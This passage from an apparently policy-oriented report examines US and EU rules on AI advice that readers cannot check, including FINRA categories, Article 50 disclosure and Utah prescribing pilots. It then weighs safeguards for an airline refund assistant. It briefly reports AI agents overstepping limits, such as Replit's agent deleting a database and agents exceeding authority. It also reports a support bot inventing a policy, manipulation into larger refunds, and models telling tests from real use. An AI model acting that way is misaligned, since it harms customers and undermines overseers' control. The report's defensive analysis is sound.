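US states license doctors and therapists, and several have passed laws on AI that does these professionals' work or uses their titles. Illinois has the strictest law described here. Since August 2025, it has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy. A therapist may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's written consent, for support in sessions that the therapist records or transcribes. The AI may not hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, and it may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

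Software therefore cannot lawfully send a treatment plan to a client unless a therapist reads it first. A similar Nevada law, passed in 2025, bars companies from offering AI that provides mental health care for which a person would need a licence, and from claiming that their AI can provide it.

Utah requires disclosure instead. A mental health chatbot there must tell users that it is an AI before they first use it, again if they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. The chatbot can then continue the conversation, which Illinois would not allow if it amounted to therapy.

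Bans on AI therapy apply most clearly to products that companies sell as therapy. People in distress also turn to general assistants, as the lawsuits against OpenAI show, and deciding when those conversations become therapy is harder. The bans also take therapy chatbots away from some people who can't find or afford a therapist. Whether those people are better off without the chatbot depends on how good it is and what they do instead. Neither a ban nor a disclosure rule requires anyone to find this out.

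California has concentrated on titles. Since January 2026 it has barred developers and deployers from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A chatbot that calls itself a doctor breaks the law, but one that gives the same advice without implying that a licensed professional is involved may not. The rule addresses one reason for misplaced trust but doesn't make the advice easier to check.

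An earlier California law, in force since 2025, comes closer to making safeguards depend on whether a professional reader checks the message. When a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must include a notice that an AI wrote it and instructions for contacting a human. The clinic can leave both out if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

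### FINRA's three audiences

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokerage firms, classifies firms' written communications by who receives them. Its Rule 2210 has three categories, and a firm's internal messages fall mostly under other rules.

| Category | Who receives it | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A qualified manager, called a registered principal, must usually approve it before first use |
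| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | Supervise it and review it, usually without approving each message in advance |
| Institutional communication | Only institutional investors, such as banks and insurers | Have written review procedures, and train staff and follow up if nobody reviews every item before use |
| Internal communication | The firm's own staff | Review messages on certain subjects under a separate supervision rule, and keep records |

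Firms must make everything in the first three categories fair and balanced, with explanations suited to the audience. They may not treat a document as institutional if they have reason to believe that someone will pass it on to retail investors. The audience therefore includes anyone likely to end up reading the document. An internal agent's summary of a fund, written for brokers, would have to meet the same standards once a broker pasted it into an email to a client.

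A retail investor is anyone who is not an institutional investor, whether or not they have an account at the firm. Any person or organisation with at least $50 million in assets counts as institutional. Someone who recently inherited that sum may know less about bonds than a retired bank clerk, although they can afford an adviser. The threshold has the same weakness as Anthropic's exemption for dealings between businesses.

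FINRA applies the same categories to AI. In its published answers to firms' questions, it says that a chatbot's messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on the type and number of recipients. The firm is responsible for the content whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Prior approval is hard to combine with a chatbot that composes its answers live. If a brokerage's chatbot tells one retail customer what a fund charges, the answer looks like correspondence, which nobody needs to approve in advance. But if the chatbot gives the same answer to 26 retail customers within 30 days, it starts to look like a retail communication, which a principal should have approved before the first customer saw it.

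The result then depends on whether two answers count as the same only when their wording is identical or whenever their meaning is. Almost nothing that a language model writes will reach 26 people in identical wording, but answers to most common questions will pass the threshold within days if the same meaning is enough. Counting by meaning fits the risk better, because models often repeat a mistake in different words. A firm can avoid the problem by having a principal approve a set of standard answers for the chatbot to choose from, though the chatbot will then handle unusual questions less well.

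FINRA has faced a similar problem with live online forums. It does not require prior approval for firms' posts there, and lets firms supervise them in the same way as correspondence. This is a practical compromise, but reviewing a post afterwards can't help a customer who has already bought a fund because of it.

For agents that take actions, FINRA pays more attention to what the agent can do than to who is reading. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without a person validating the action or go beyond the authority the user meant to give them. They may also mishandle sensitive data, or take so many steps that the firm can't reconstruct what happened. FINRA suggests that firms monitor what their agents can access, decide where a person should be involved, track agents' actions and limit what they may do. These concerns and suggestions apply as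 much to an agent that settles trades for the back office as to one that talks to customers.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers every industry. Its Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, explain how the Commission reads it. The guidelines are not binding, but breaches of the article itself can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower.)

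Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An airline that builds its own website assistant is therefore both the provider and, in the sense used here, the deployer.

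One prominent notice that people are dealing with AI will usually do. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including conversations with children or people in distress, advice on health, law or finance, and the handling of complaints. An airline's refund assistant could well fall into the last group. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a general statement that services on the website use AI. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives "I am a digital assistant" as another inadequate wording.

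Agents must also disclose who they are acting for. If a passenger's AI agent phones the airline to claim a refund, it should tell the clerk that it is an AI and name the passenger. Here the disclosure prevents a customer's agent from misleading an employee. The agent should also identify itself as an AI to the passenger at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't apply where this is obvious. The European Commission judges obviousness by the likely audience and wants "almost no doubt left". Its examples include diagnostic tools that only trained health professionals use, and internal HR or IT support assistants for trained staff who know that they are using AI. A customer helpdesk chatbot does not qualify, because customers may think that a person wrote the reply.

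That distinction is sensible for deciding who needs to be told about the AI, but it does not identify who can check the AI's answers. An employee may know that the benefits assistant is a bot and still be unable to check its answer.

The duty also doesn't cover the airline's call centre, since the caller deals with a clerk and not with the software. The European Commission warns providers not to avoid disclosure on the grounds that a human might step in. A service that mixes AI and human replies must disclose each AI reply unless a person has "properly reviewed" and sent it. The guidelines don't define proper review of a chat reply. It would be hard to decide whether Alibaba's customer-service staff, who spent about seven seconds on each suggestion, met that standard.

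Article 50 also requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on what it produces, so that software can recognise the output as artificial. The European Commission exempts some output that stays inside an organisation, but only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is strictly technical, such as an engineering design or technical instructions.
2. Only a limited, predefined group of people will see it, all of them acting professionally within the provider's or deployer's organisation.
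3. Nobody intends to share it outside, and safeguards such as access controls guard against foreseeable misuse.

Many internal agents don't qualify for the exemption. The call-centre assistant's drafts fail the third condition because they are meant for callers. An HR bot's answer about parental leave stays inside the company but is probably not strictly technical. Public and consumer-facing systems can't use the exemption.

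### What disclosure does for the reader

The European Commission says disclosure should help people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and adjust how much they trust an AI. It can do this when the reader would otherwise have thought a person was replying. Cursor's customers were told of a false login policy in an email from "Sam", and some might have doubted it if the email had said Sam was a bot.

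In other cases the notice doesn't address the problem, because knowing that an answer came from an AI doesn't tell the reader whether it is right. Even the standard warning about ChatGPT's mistakes made no difference to medical students, and an Article 50 notice doesn't have to mention mistakes. For some readers a notice might increase trust, if the Hamm court was right about consumers' confidence in machines.

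Machine-readable marks have a similar limit. As DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) explains, a mark can show that an AI generated something, but not whether the content is accurate or lawful. A customer who ran a detector on the airline's refund promise would learn that an AI wrote it, which the website had already disclosed, but not whether the promise was accurate.

A notice would be more useful if it also told the reader what to do next. The airline's assistant could say that it is an AI, that it can't see which fare the customer bought, and that the booking confirmation states whether the ticket is refundable. Article 50 requires only the statement that it is an AI, but allows the other two.

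### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, less than two weeks before the Act's Article 50 took effect. The regulation did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. It did give generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, a grace period that has just ended.

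The longer delays apply to high-risk systems, which must meet much stricter requirements. In *AI Act*, the law firm partner Kowalski (2026) gives the new dates. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and access to essential services. Assessing people's creditworthiness is one of these uses, as the law firm Cobalt notes. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

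The postponed requirements address weak human review more directly than Article 50 does. Providers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias. Deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. A loan applicant whose bank nearly always follows a credit score never talks to the software, so Article 50's chatbot notice does not help them. The requirements that would help will not apply until December 2027, though EU data protection law already gives the applicant some protection.

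European and American regulators also treat the human reviewer differently. In the United States, software that advises a health professional can be exempt from device regulation because the professional is there to review its advice. According to Kowalski, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The organisation must provide human oversight to comply, but can't use it to claim an exemption.

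Given the evidence that reviewers miss many errors, the EU approach offers better protection, because its other requirements still apply when the review fails. It also costs more and may deter developers from offering useful tools. The Act partly addresses this by exempting systems that pose no significant risk and do only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human's assessment. However, providers decide whether their own systems qualify, and a provider could easily describe a score that a caseworker nearly always follows as preparation.

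### Four recurring devices

Most of these rules use one or more of the same four devices.

| Device | Examples | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by audience | The FDA's exemption, FINRA's categories, the EU's exception for trained staff | A licence, wealth or training being a good sign that the reader can cope |
| Disclosure | Article 50, Utah's law on mental health chatbots | The reader knowing what to do with the information |
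| Prior approval | FINRA's rule on retail communications, Illinois's rule on treatment plans | Someone having the time and skill to judge each output |
| Access to a human | California's rule on messages to patients | Enough staff to respond |

Prior approval is the only rule that checks each answer before it reaches the public, but it takes a lot of staff time at scale. If the airline's assistant gave 100,000 answers a month and a manager spent two minutes approving each, the work would take about 3,300 hours a month, or some 20 full-time managers. Approving 200 standard answers in advance would take one manager about a week, even at ten minutes each. Device regulation avoids the need to read every output by judging the product once, before it goes on sale. For an agent that can say almost anything, that judgement depends on how well tests predict real use, and in the Oxford trial they predicted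 real users' results poorly.

Regulators sometimes let human review replace disclosure. California clinics can omit the AI notice if a health care provider has reviewed the message. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has a similar exception. It requires a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission says the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, checking at least the facts, and that a spell-check or quick sign-off doesn't count.

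California's law requires only that a provider read and review a message for the clinic to omit the AI notice. A clinic that dislikes the notice therefore has a reason to have a busy nurse review every draft. If the nurse skims a draft, the patient receives a message that nobody has properly checked, with no sign that an AI wrote it and no instructions for reaching someone who could correct it.

Access to a human is the least common of the four. Article 50 requires an agent to identify itself but not to offer a human alternative. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when software alone makes a significant decision about them, such as refusing a loan, but a wrong answer to a question does not usually count as such a decision. California requires clinics to tell patients how to contact a person but does not limit the wait for a reply.

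## Safeguards that take the place of the reader's check

A clerk in the airline's call centre who reads the assistant's draft can compare it with the fare rules, ask whether the airline cancelled the flight, decline a payment that the airline doesn't owe and notice that the caller is in tears. On the website, nobody does any of this before the customer reads the answer, so the airline has to give each job to ordinary software, a rule that staff write in advance or a person who steps in later. In terms of the harm formula, the airline can't count on customers to detect errors, so it has to reduce the number of errors or the harm each one does.

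There is less evidence on how well these safeguards work than on the problems they address. The case for several of them is based on what a few organisations do, or on arithmetic.

### Limiting what a public-facing agent can say and do

If readers don't know the rules, the deployer can restrict the agent to questions the deployer has prepared for. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in Utah in which an AI diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk medicines that patients apply to the skin. Fixed rules make it turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Nolla says the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports.

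A narrow scope also gives manipulators fewer ways to misuse the agent. But the limits depend on the information users provide. A rule about pregnancy won't protect a patient who doesn't mention being pregnant, so the agent has to ask about every fact on which a rule depends.

The scope of these tools also tends to grow. Nolla is exploring prescribing birth control, and its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Discussing an earlier Utah pilot, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after approval with less scrutiny than it first received. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises her argument.

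For policies and prices, the airline can have staff write the answers and limit the agent to choosing among them. Customers usually can't look up the rule themselves, so staff check it for them in advance. Approved wording would have prevented Cursor's invented login policy. It would not stop an agent from choosing the answer about voluntary cancellations for a customer whose flight the airline cancelled. Approved answers can also go out of date, so each one needs a named owner and an expiry date.

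Limits on payments reduce the cost of the errors that remain. The website assistant might refund up to $300 by itself if the booking system confirms that the ticket qualifies. The payment software has to enforce the limit, because a manipulator can keep arguing with a language model until it approves a larger refund. Someone could still take $15,000 by getting $300 from each of 50 bookings, so the airline also needs a limit per customer and a daily total at which payments stop until someone investigates.

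The limits must cover promises as well as payments. The chatbot that agreed to a $3,000 payout for a Utah homeowner's air conditioner apparently had no power to send the money. If the airline's assistant can't pay a customer $1,000, it shouldn't be able to promise the money either.

### Testing with members of the public

None of these limits helps a customer who misunderstands a correct answer. To find out how often that happens, the deployer has to watch real people use the agent, which Bean and colleagues recommend before any public release in health care. In their trial, exam scores predicted little about such problems, but the conversations showed some of what went wrong. Several people asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

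An airline could run a similar test by recruiting people who have never worked in travel. It should give them a situation and a booking, let them write their own questions, and record what they do next, because someone can get an accurate reply and still buy the wrong ticket.

People spending pretend money may behave differently from stranded passengers, and the results apply only to the version they used. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones could break their agents, so a deployer that changes the model should repeat the test. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, which is another weakness of testing before release. The report focuses on dangerous capabilities, which matter little for refunds, but this weakness is another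 reason to keep checking after launch.

### Handing over to someone who can decide

A public-facing agent needs a handoff, the transfer of a conversation or decision to a person who can settle it, much as a clerk refers a difficult case to a supervisor. In Utah's prescribing pilots, the AI must hand over to a person if a patient's condition seems to be getting worse, the patient's identity or records don't match, or there is any other safety concern. Patients can also ask for a person at any point without giving a reason.

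The Utah Office of AI Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". Most deployers do have an incentive to escalate less, since a company that installs a chatbot to save on staff has a reason to make the staff hard to reach.

The best figures on how often an agent passes cases to a human come from Doctronic, whose AI has renewed existing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians thought 31% of those handoffs, about 9% of all cases, were overly cautious. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic.

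If the airline's assistant handed clerks 28% of its 100,000 conversations a month, and each took six minutes, the work would take 2,800 hours, or about 17 full-time clerks. At 10%, it would take 1,000 hours, or about six clerks.

A queue with too few staff gets longer every hour. If 110 customers an hour join it and the clerks can help only 100, 80 people are waiting after eight hours, and the last of them waits another 48 minutes. A storm that cancels 200 flights will produce far more handoffs than that, on the day when customers most need a person. The airline could offer callbacks and extend refund deadlines for anyone in the queue, so that the wait doesn't cost them money. It also has to give its clerks the authority to make exceptions, because a clerk who can only repeat the rule the assistant already quoted can't settle anything.

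### Finding and correcting errors afterwards

Customers rarely report errors, so the airline has to look for them. If 1% of its 100,000 monthly answers are wrong and 2% of misled customers complain, as in the earlier examples, it receives 20 complaints a month. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain about three wrong answers, so the airline would have to sample about 2,000 to find 20. Reviewing that many at three minutes each would take 100 hours a month.

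Sampling is worth doing even if it finds no more errors than complaints do, because it finds different ones. For example, a reviewer looking at the booking can notice that the assistant wrongly refused a refund. But reviewers, like other readers, can accept a plausible answer too readily.

Random samples often miss rare errors. An error that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,000. Reviewers should therefore also read every conversation that led to a large payment or mentioned suicide, and some of those in which the customer asked the same thing twice. The airline could also ask customers a few weeks after the conversation whether they received the refund they expected. Similarly, Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, according to KSL.

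These safeguards all depend on stored transcripts. Each transcript should include the date, the version of the assistant and the documents it used, so that staff can work out why an answer was wrong. Customers should receive a copy rather than have to rely on a screenshot, as Moffatt did. But a store of conversations with bereaved or distressed customers is a target for thieves, so the airline needs to delete old records and restrict who can read the rest.

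Finally, the airline needs a rule for handling wrong answers. It could reasonably honour any promise that an ordinary customer could have believed, and otherwise correct the statement quickly and pay for any loss it caused. Under this rule, Air Canada would have paid Moffatt promptly, and the shopper with the 80% discount code would have received nothing. Staff should apply the rule to everyone who received the same answer, not only to those who complain.

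Utah requires more of the companies in its pilots than most deployers would do by choice. The companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms, and they must either self-insure or carry insurance that covers the AI's clinical risks.

### Making an employee's check work

The airline already has a reader in the call centre, but the seven seconds that Alibaba's staff spent on each suggestion indicate that this reader may not be checking much.

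Giving staff more time to check is the most obvious remedy and one of the more expensive. An extra 30 seconds on each of 100,000 drafts a month would take 833 hours, or about five full-time jobs. The airline could save most of that time by reserving the extra checks for drafts that include a promise of money. Many other workplaces are less rushed. Pan and colleagues found that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and an employee who can wait that long for an answer can presumably spend a minute checking it. Staff also need a clear duty to check, and targets that allow for the time it takes.

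The case for asking clerks to decide before they see the assistant's advice is weaker, because physicians who answered first did no better in the trial by Everett and colleagues. It might be worth the time for unusual and expensive decisions, such as refunding a group booking, if the assistant doesn't receive the clerk's answer. For routine questions, clerks would soon enter any answer just to reach the next screen.

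A deployer can estimate how many errors its staff miss by planting some, which it can't do by counting the errors they report. Suppose the airline slips 100 wrong drafts a month into the email replies its clerks check, and the clerks reject 60. They probably catch between 50% and 70% of errors of that kind. If the airline planted 20 and the clerks rejected 12, the range would be about 36% to 81%. The method therefore works better for a team than for one clerk, who would see fewer planted errors.

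If the clerk accepts a planted draft, the software has to stop it from reaching the customer. That is simple with email but impossible if the clerk reads the draft aloud on the phone, so phone staff would need practice calls. The planted errors should be copies of real ones that staff once missed. If the errors are too easy to spot, the airline will think its clerks are more careful than they are.

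An internal agent that acts needs narrow permissions, enforced by software that the agent can't change. Reading drafts more carefully would not have stopped Replit's agent from deleting the database. The call-centre assistant, for example, should be able to open the caller's booking but not export the passenger list. Permissions tend to widen because someone grants access for an urgent job and forgets to remove it, so access should expire automatically. The agent should also have its own account, because if it runs under an employee's login, it can do whatever that employee can.

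Human confirmation suits actions that nobody can undo. Clerks who have to confirm 200 routine actions a day will click without reading, so the airline should ask for confirmation rarely. Each request should show exactly what will happen, such as a $4,800 refund to a card that the customer didn't use for the booking. An attacker with a clerk's login could also click "confirm", so a second employee should approve the largest payments from a different computer.

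### Staged release in Utah

Staged release means starting with human approval of every output and loosening it as the record of reviewed cases grows. Utah law allows the state's AI office and the agency that regulates a profession to relax a state rule for one company, for up to a year at first. The Nolla pilot has three stages:

1. Two Utah-licensed physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. This covers the first 100 patients.
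2. The AI issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This covers up to 500 patients.
3. A physician reviews a sample of at least 10% each month, as well as every reported side effect.

The patient numbers come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which also reports that the first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Accounts of the reviews differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes review by one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and reviews of weekly samples in the third.

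To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The AI must also have missed no case that the fixed rules should have stopped. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, Nolla must report it within 24 hours and return to physician review of every prescription. This return to full review is an important part of the design, and an airline that copied only the three stages would omit it.

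The rate at which physicians agree with an AI depends on whose approval counts. In the Doctronic pilot, the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal was fine. Agreement was 97% when approval from either physician counted. With a 95% threshold like Nolla's, the pilot would fail under the first method and pass under the second, so a deployer should choose the method before it sees the results.

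Automation bias can also inflate agreement if reviewers see the AI's recommendation before deciding. In a low-volume pilot, it would take little extra work to have some reviewers choose a treatment from the patient's photos before seeing the AI's choice, or to insert a few deliberately wrong prescriptions.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the state's first attempt, the Doctronic pilot. In a letter of 20 April, it complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that even renewing a prescription requires clinical judgement. The AI office then formed a working group with the board, whose members helped develop the Nolla pilot. Federal law may still be an obstacle, because a state can't waive it. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs the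 FDA's permission.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers check *n* cases and find no harmful errors. If the true rate of harmful errors is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a rate of 3%, the chance of 100 clean cases is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. After 100 clean cases, the reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. In general, the limit is about 3/*n*, so it falls to 0.6% after 500 cases. (Fadul described the second stage to KSL as the next 500 patients or so, which would make 600 in total and lower the limit to 0.5%.)

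A perfect record is a weaker guarantee than it might seem. If Nolla treated another 10,000 patients, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 harmful prescriptions.

The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every harmful error. If they catch only a share *d*, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*).

| Cases with no harmful error found | Reviewers catch all errors | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch one in five |
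|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% |

If reviewers are as poor at catching errors as the novices in the earlier airline example, 500 cases in which they find no errors are no stronger evidence than 100 such cases would be with perfect reviewers. Having two physicians review each case helps only if they don't overlook the same errors.

The mix of cases matters too, because reviewers see few examples of the rarer kinds. If 470 of the airline's 500 reviewed conversations are about bag sizes and 30 are about cancelled flights, a clean record puts the overall error rate below 0.6%, but the rate for cancelled flights could still be as high as 10% (3/30). A change Utah made to the Doctronic agreement addresses this. Doctronic could originally apply for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for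 each of the 191 medicines on its list. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately.

Once a deployer moves to sampling, it finds harmful errors more slowly. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are harmful, a 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since most of the harm is mild and patients can stop using the cream. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has kept emergency care and controlled substances out of the pilots.

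### When safeguards deny people help

This caution can also do harm, because every unnecessary refusal or handoff delays someone, and some people give up. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem of people not taking their medicines. Pavelle has a commercial interest in that figure, but a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an unnecessary review is clearly worse off. Nolla's patients can get a prescription within about 15 minutes, for $4.99 a month. Without Nolla, some would wait a long time to see a dermatologist, and others would never see one.

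The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, TechTarget reports, but acknowledged that less of it would eventually improve access to care. It doesn't yet know how much patients lose to overcaution. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence on benefits.

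The objection is strongest when a refusal leaves customers with no other way to get an answer. Suppose the airline's assistant would answer 95 out of 100 questions about missed connections correctly, and the airline makes it refuse them all. Customers lose 95 right answers to avoid five wrong ones. If they have nowhere else to ask, that makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. If a clerk can answer instead, customers lose only a few minutes. A deployer that can't provide staff to take over refused questions should therefore be more reluctant to make its agent refuse.

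The objection is much weaker against payment limits, transcripts and sampling, which hardly affect a customer with an ordinary question. Staged release may even increase access, since Utah probably would not have let an AI prescribe without it. The airline can also vary its safeguards by topic, letting the assistant answer freely about bag sizes and saving approved wording and handoffs for questions about money.

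### The refund assistant in the call centre and on the website

Suppose the airline's assistant handles 100,000 refund enquiries a month in each setting, and a conversation with a clerk takes six minutes. The costs below are illustrative.

| Safeguard | Call centre | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Current fare rules (shared) | One set of rules with a named owner | The same rules, plus 200 approved answers, which take about 33 hours to approve |
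| Limited access (shared) | Opens only the booking of the caller on the line | Opens only the logged-in customer's booking |
| Payment limits | A clerk approves every refund, and a second clerk confirms those above $300. If there are 2,000 of these, at a minute each, this takes 33 hours a month | Pays up to $300 if the booking system confirms that the ticket qualifies, and passes larger refunds to a clerk |
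| Check before the answer takes effect | Clerks spend an extra 30 seconds on each draft, or 833 hours a month | None. The assistant asks set questions, such as whether the airline cancelled the flight |
| Access to a person | The caller is already talking to one | Clerks take over 10% of conversations, or 1,000 hours a month |
| Looking for errors | 100 planted errors a month, which take about eight hours to prepare and review | 2,000 sampled conversations, or 100 hours a month |
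| Stored records (shared) | Drafts, and what the clerk changed | Full transcripts, with a copy for the customer |
| Correcting wrong answers (shared) | The airline honours what the clerk told the caller | The airline honours what the assistant told the customer. If this happens 100 times a month at $200 each, it costs $20,000 |
| Testing before launch | Clerks try the assistant on past cases | Members of the public try it, and clerks then approve the first 3,000 live answers, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each |

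If 1% of the assistant's answers are wrong, the 3,000 that clerks approve at launch will include about 30 errors. The clerks won't catch all of them, but each error they catch points to a fare rule or approved answer that someone can fix before customers rely on it.

The website's safeguards take about 1,100 hours of staff time a month. The call centre's take about 870, but the clerks also spend 10,000 hours on the calls, so the website needs only about a tenth as much staff time as the call centre. If the assistant handed over 28% of conversations, as Doctronic's did, the website would need 2,900 hours, still little more than a quarter of the call centre's total. Even then, at $30 an hour, the airline would save about $240,000 a month in staff costs, 12 times what it would spend on honouring the assistant's wrong promises.
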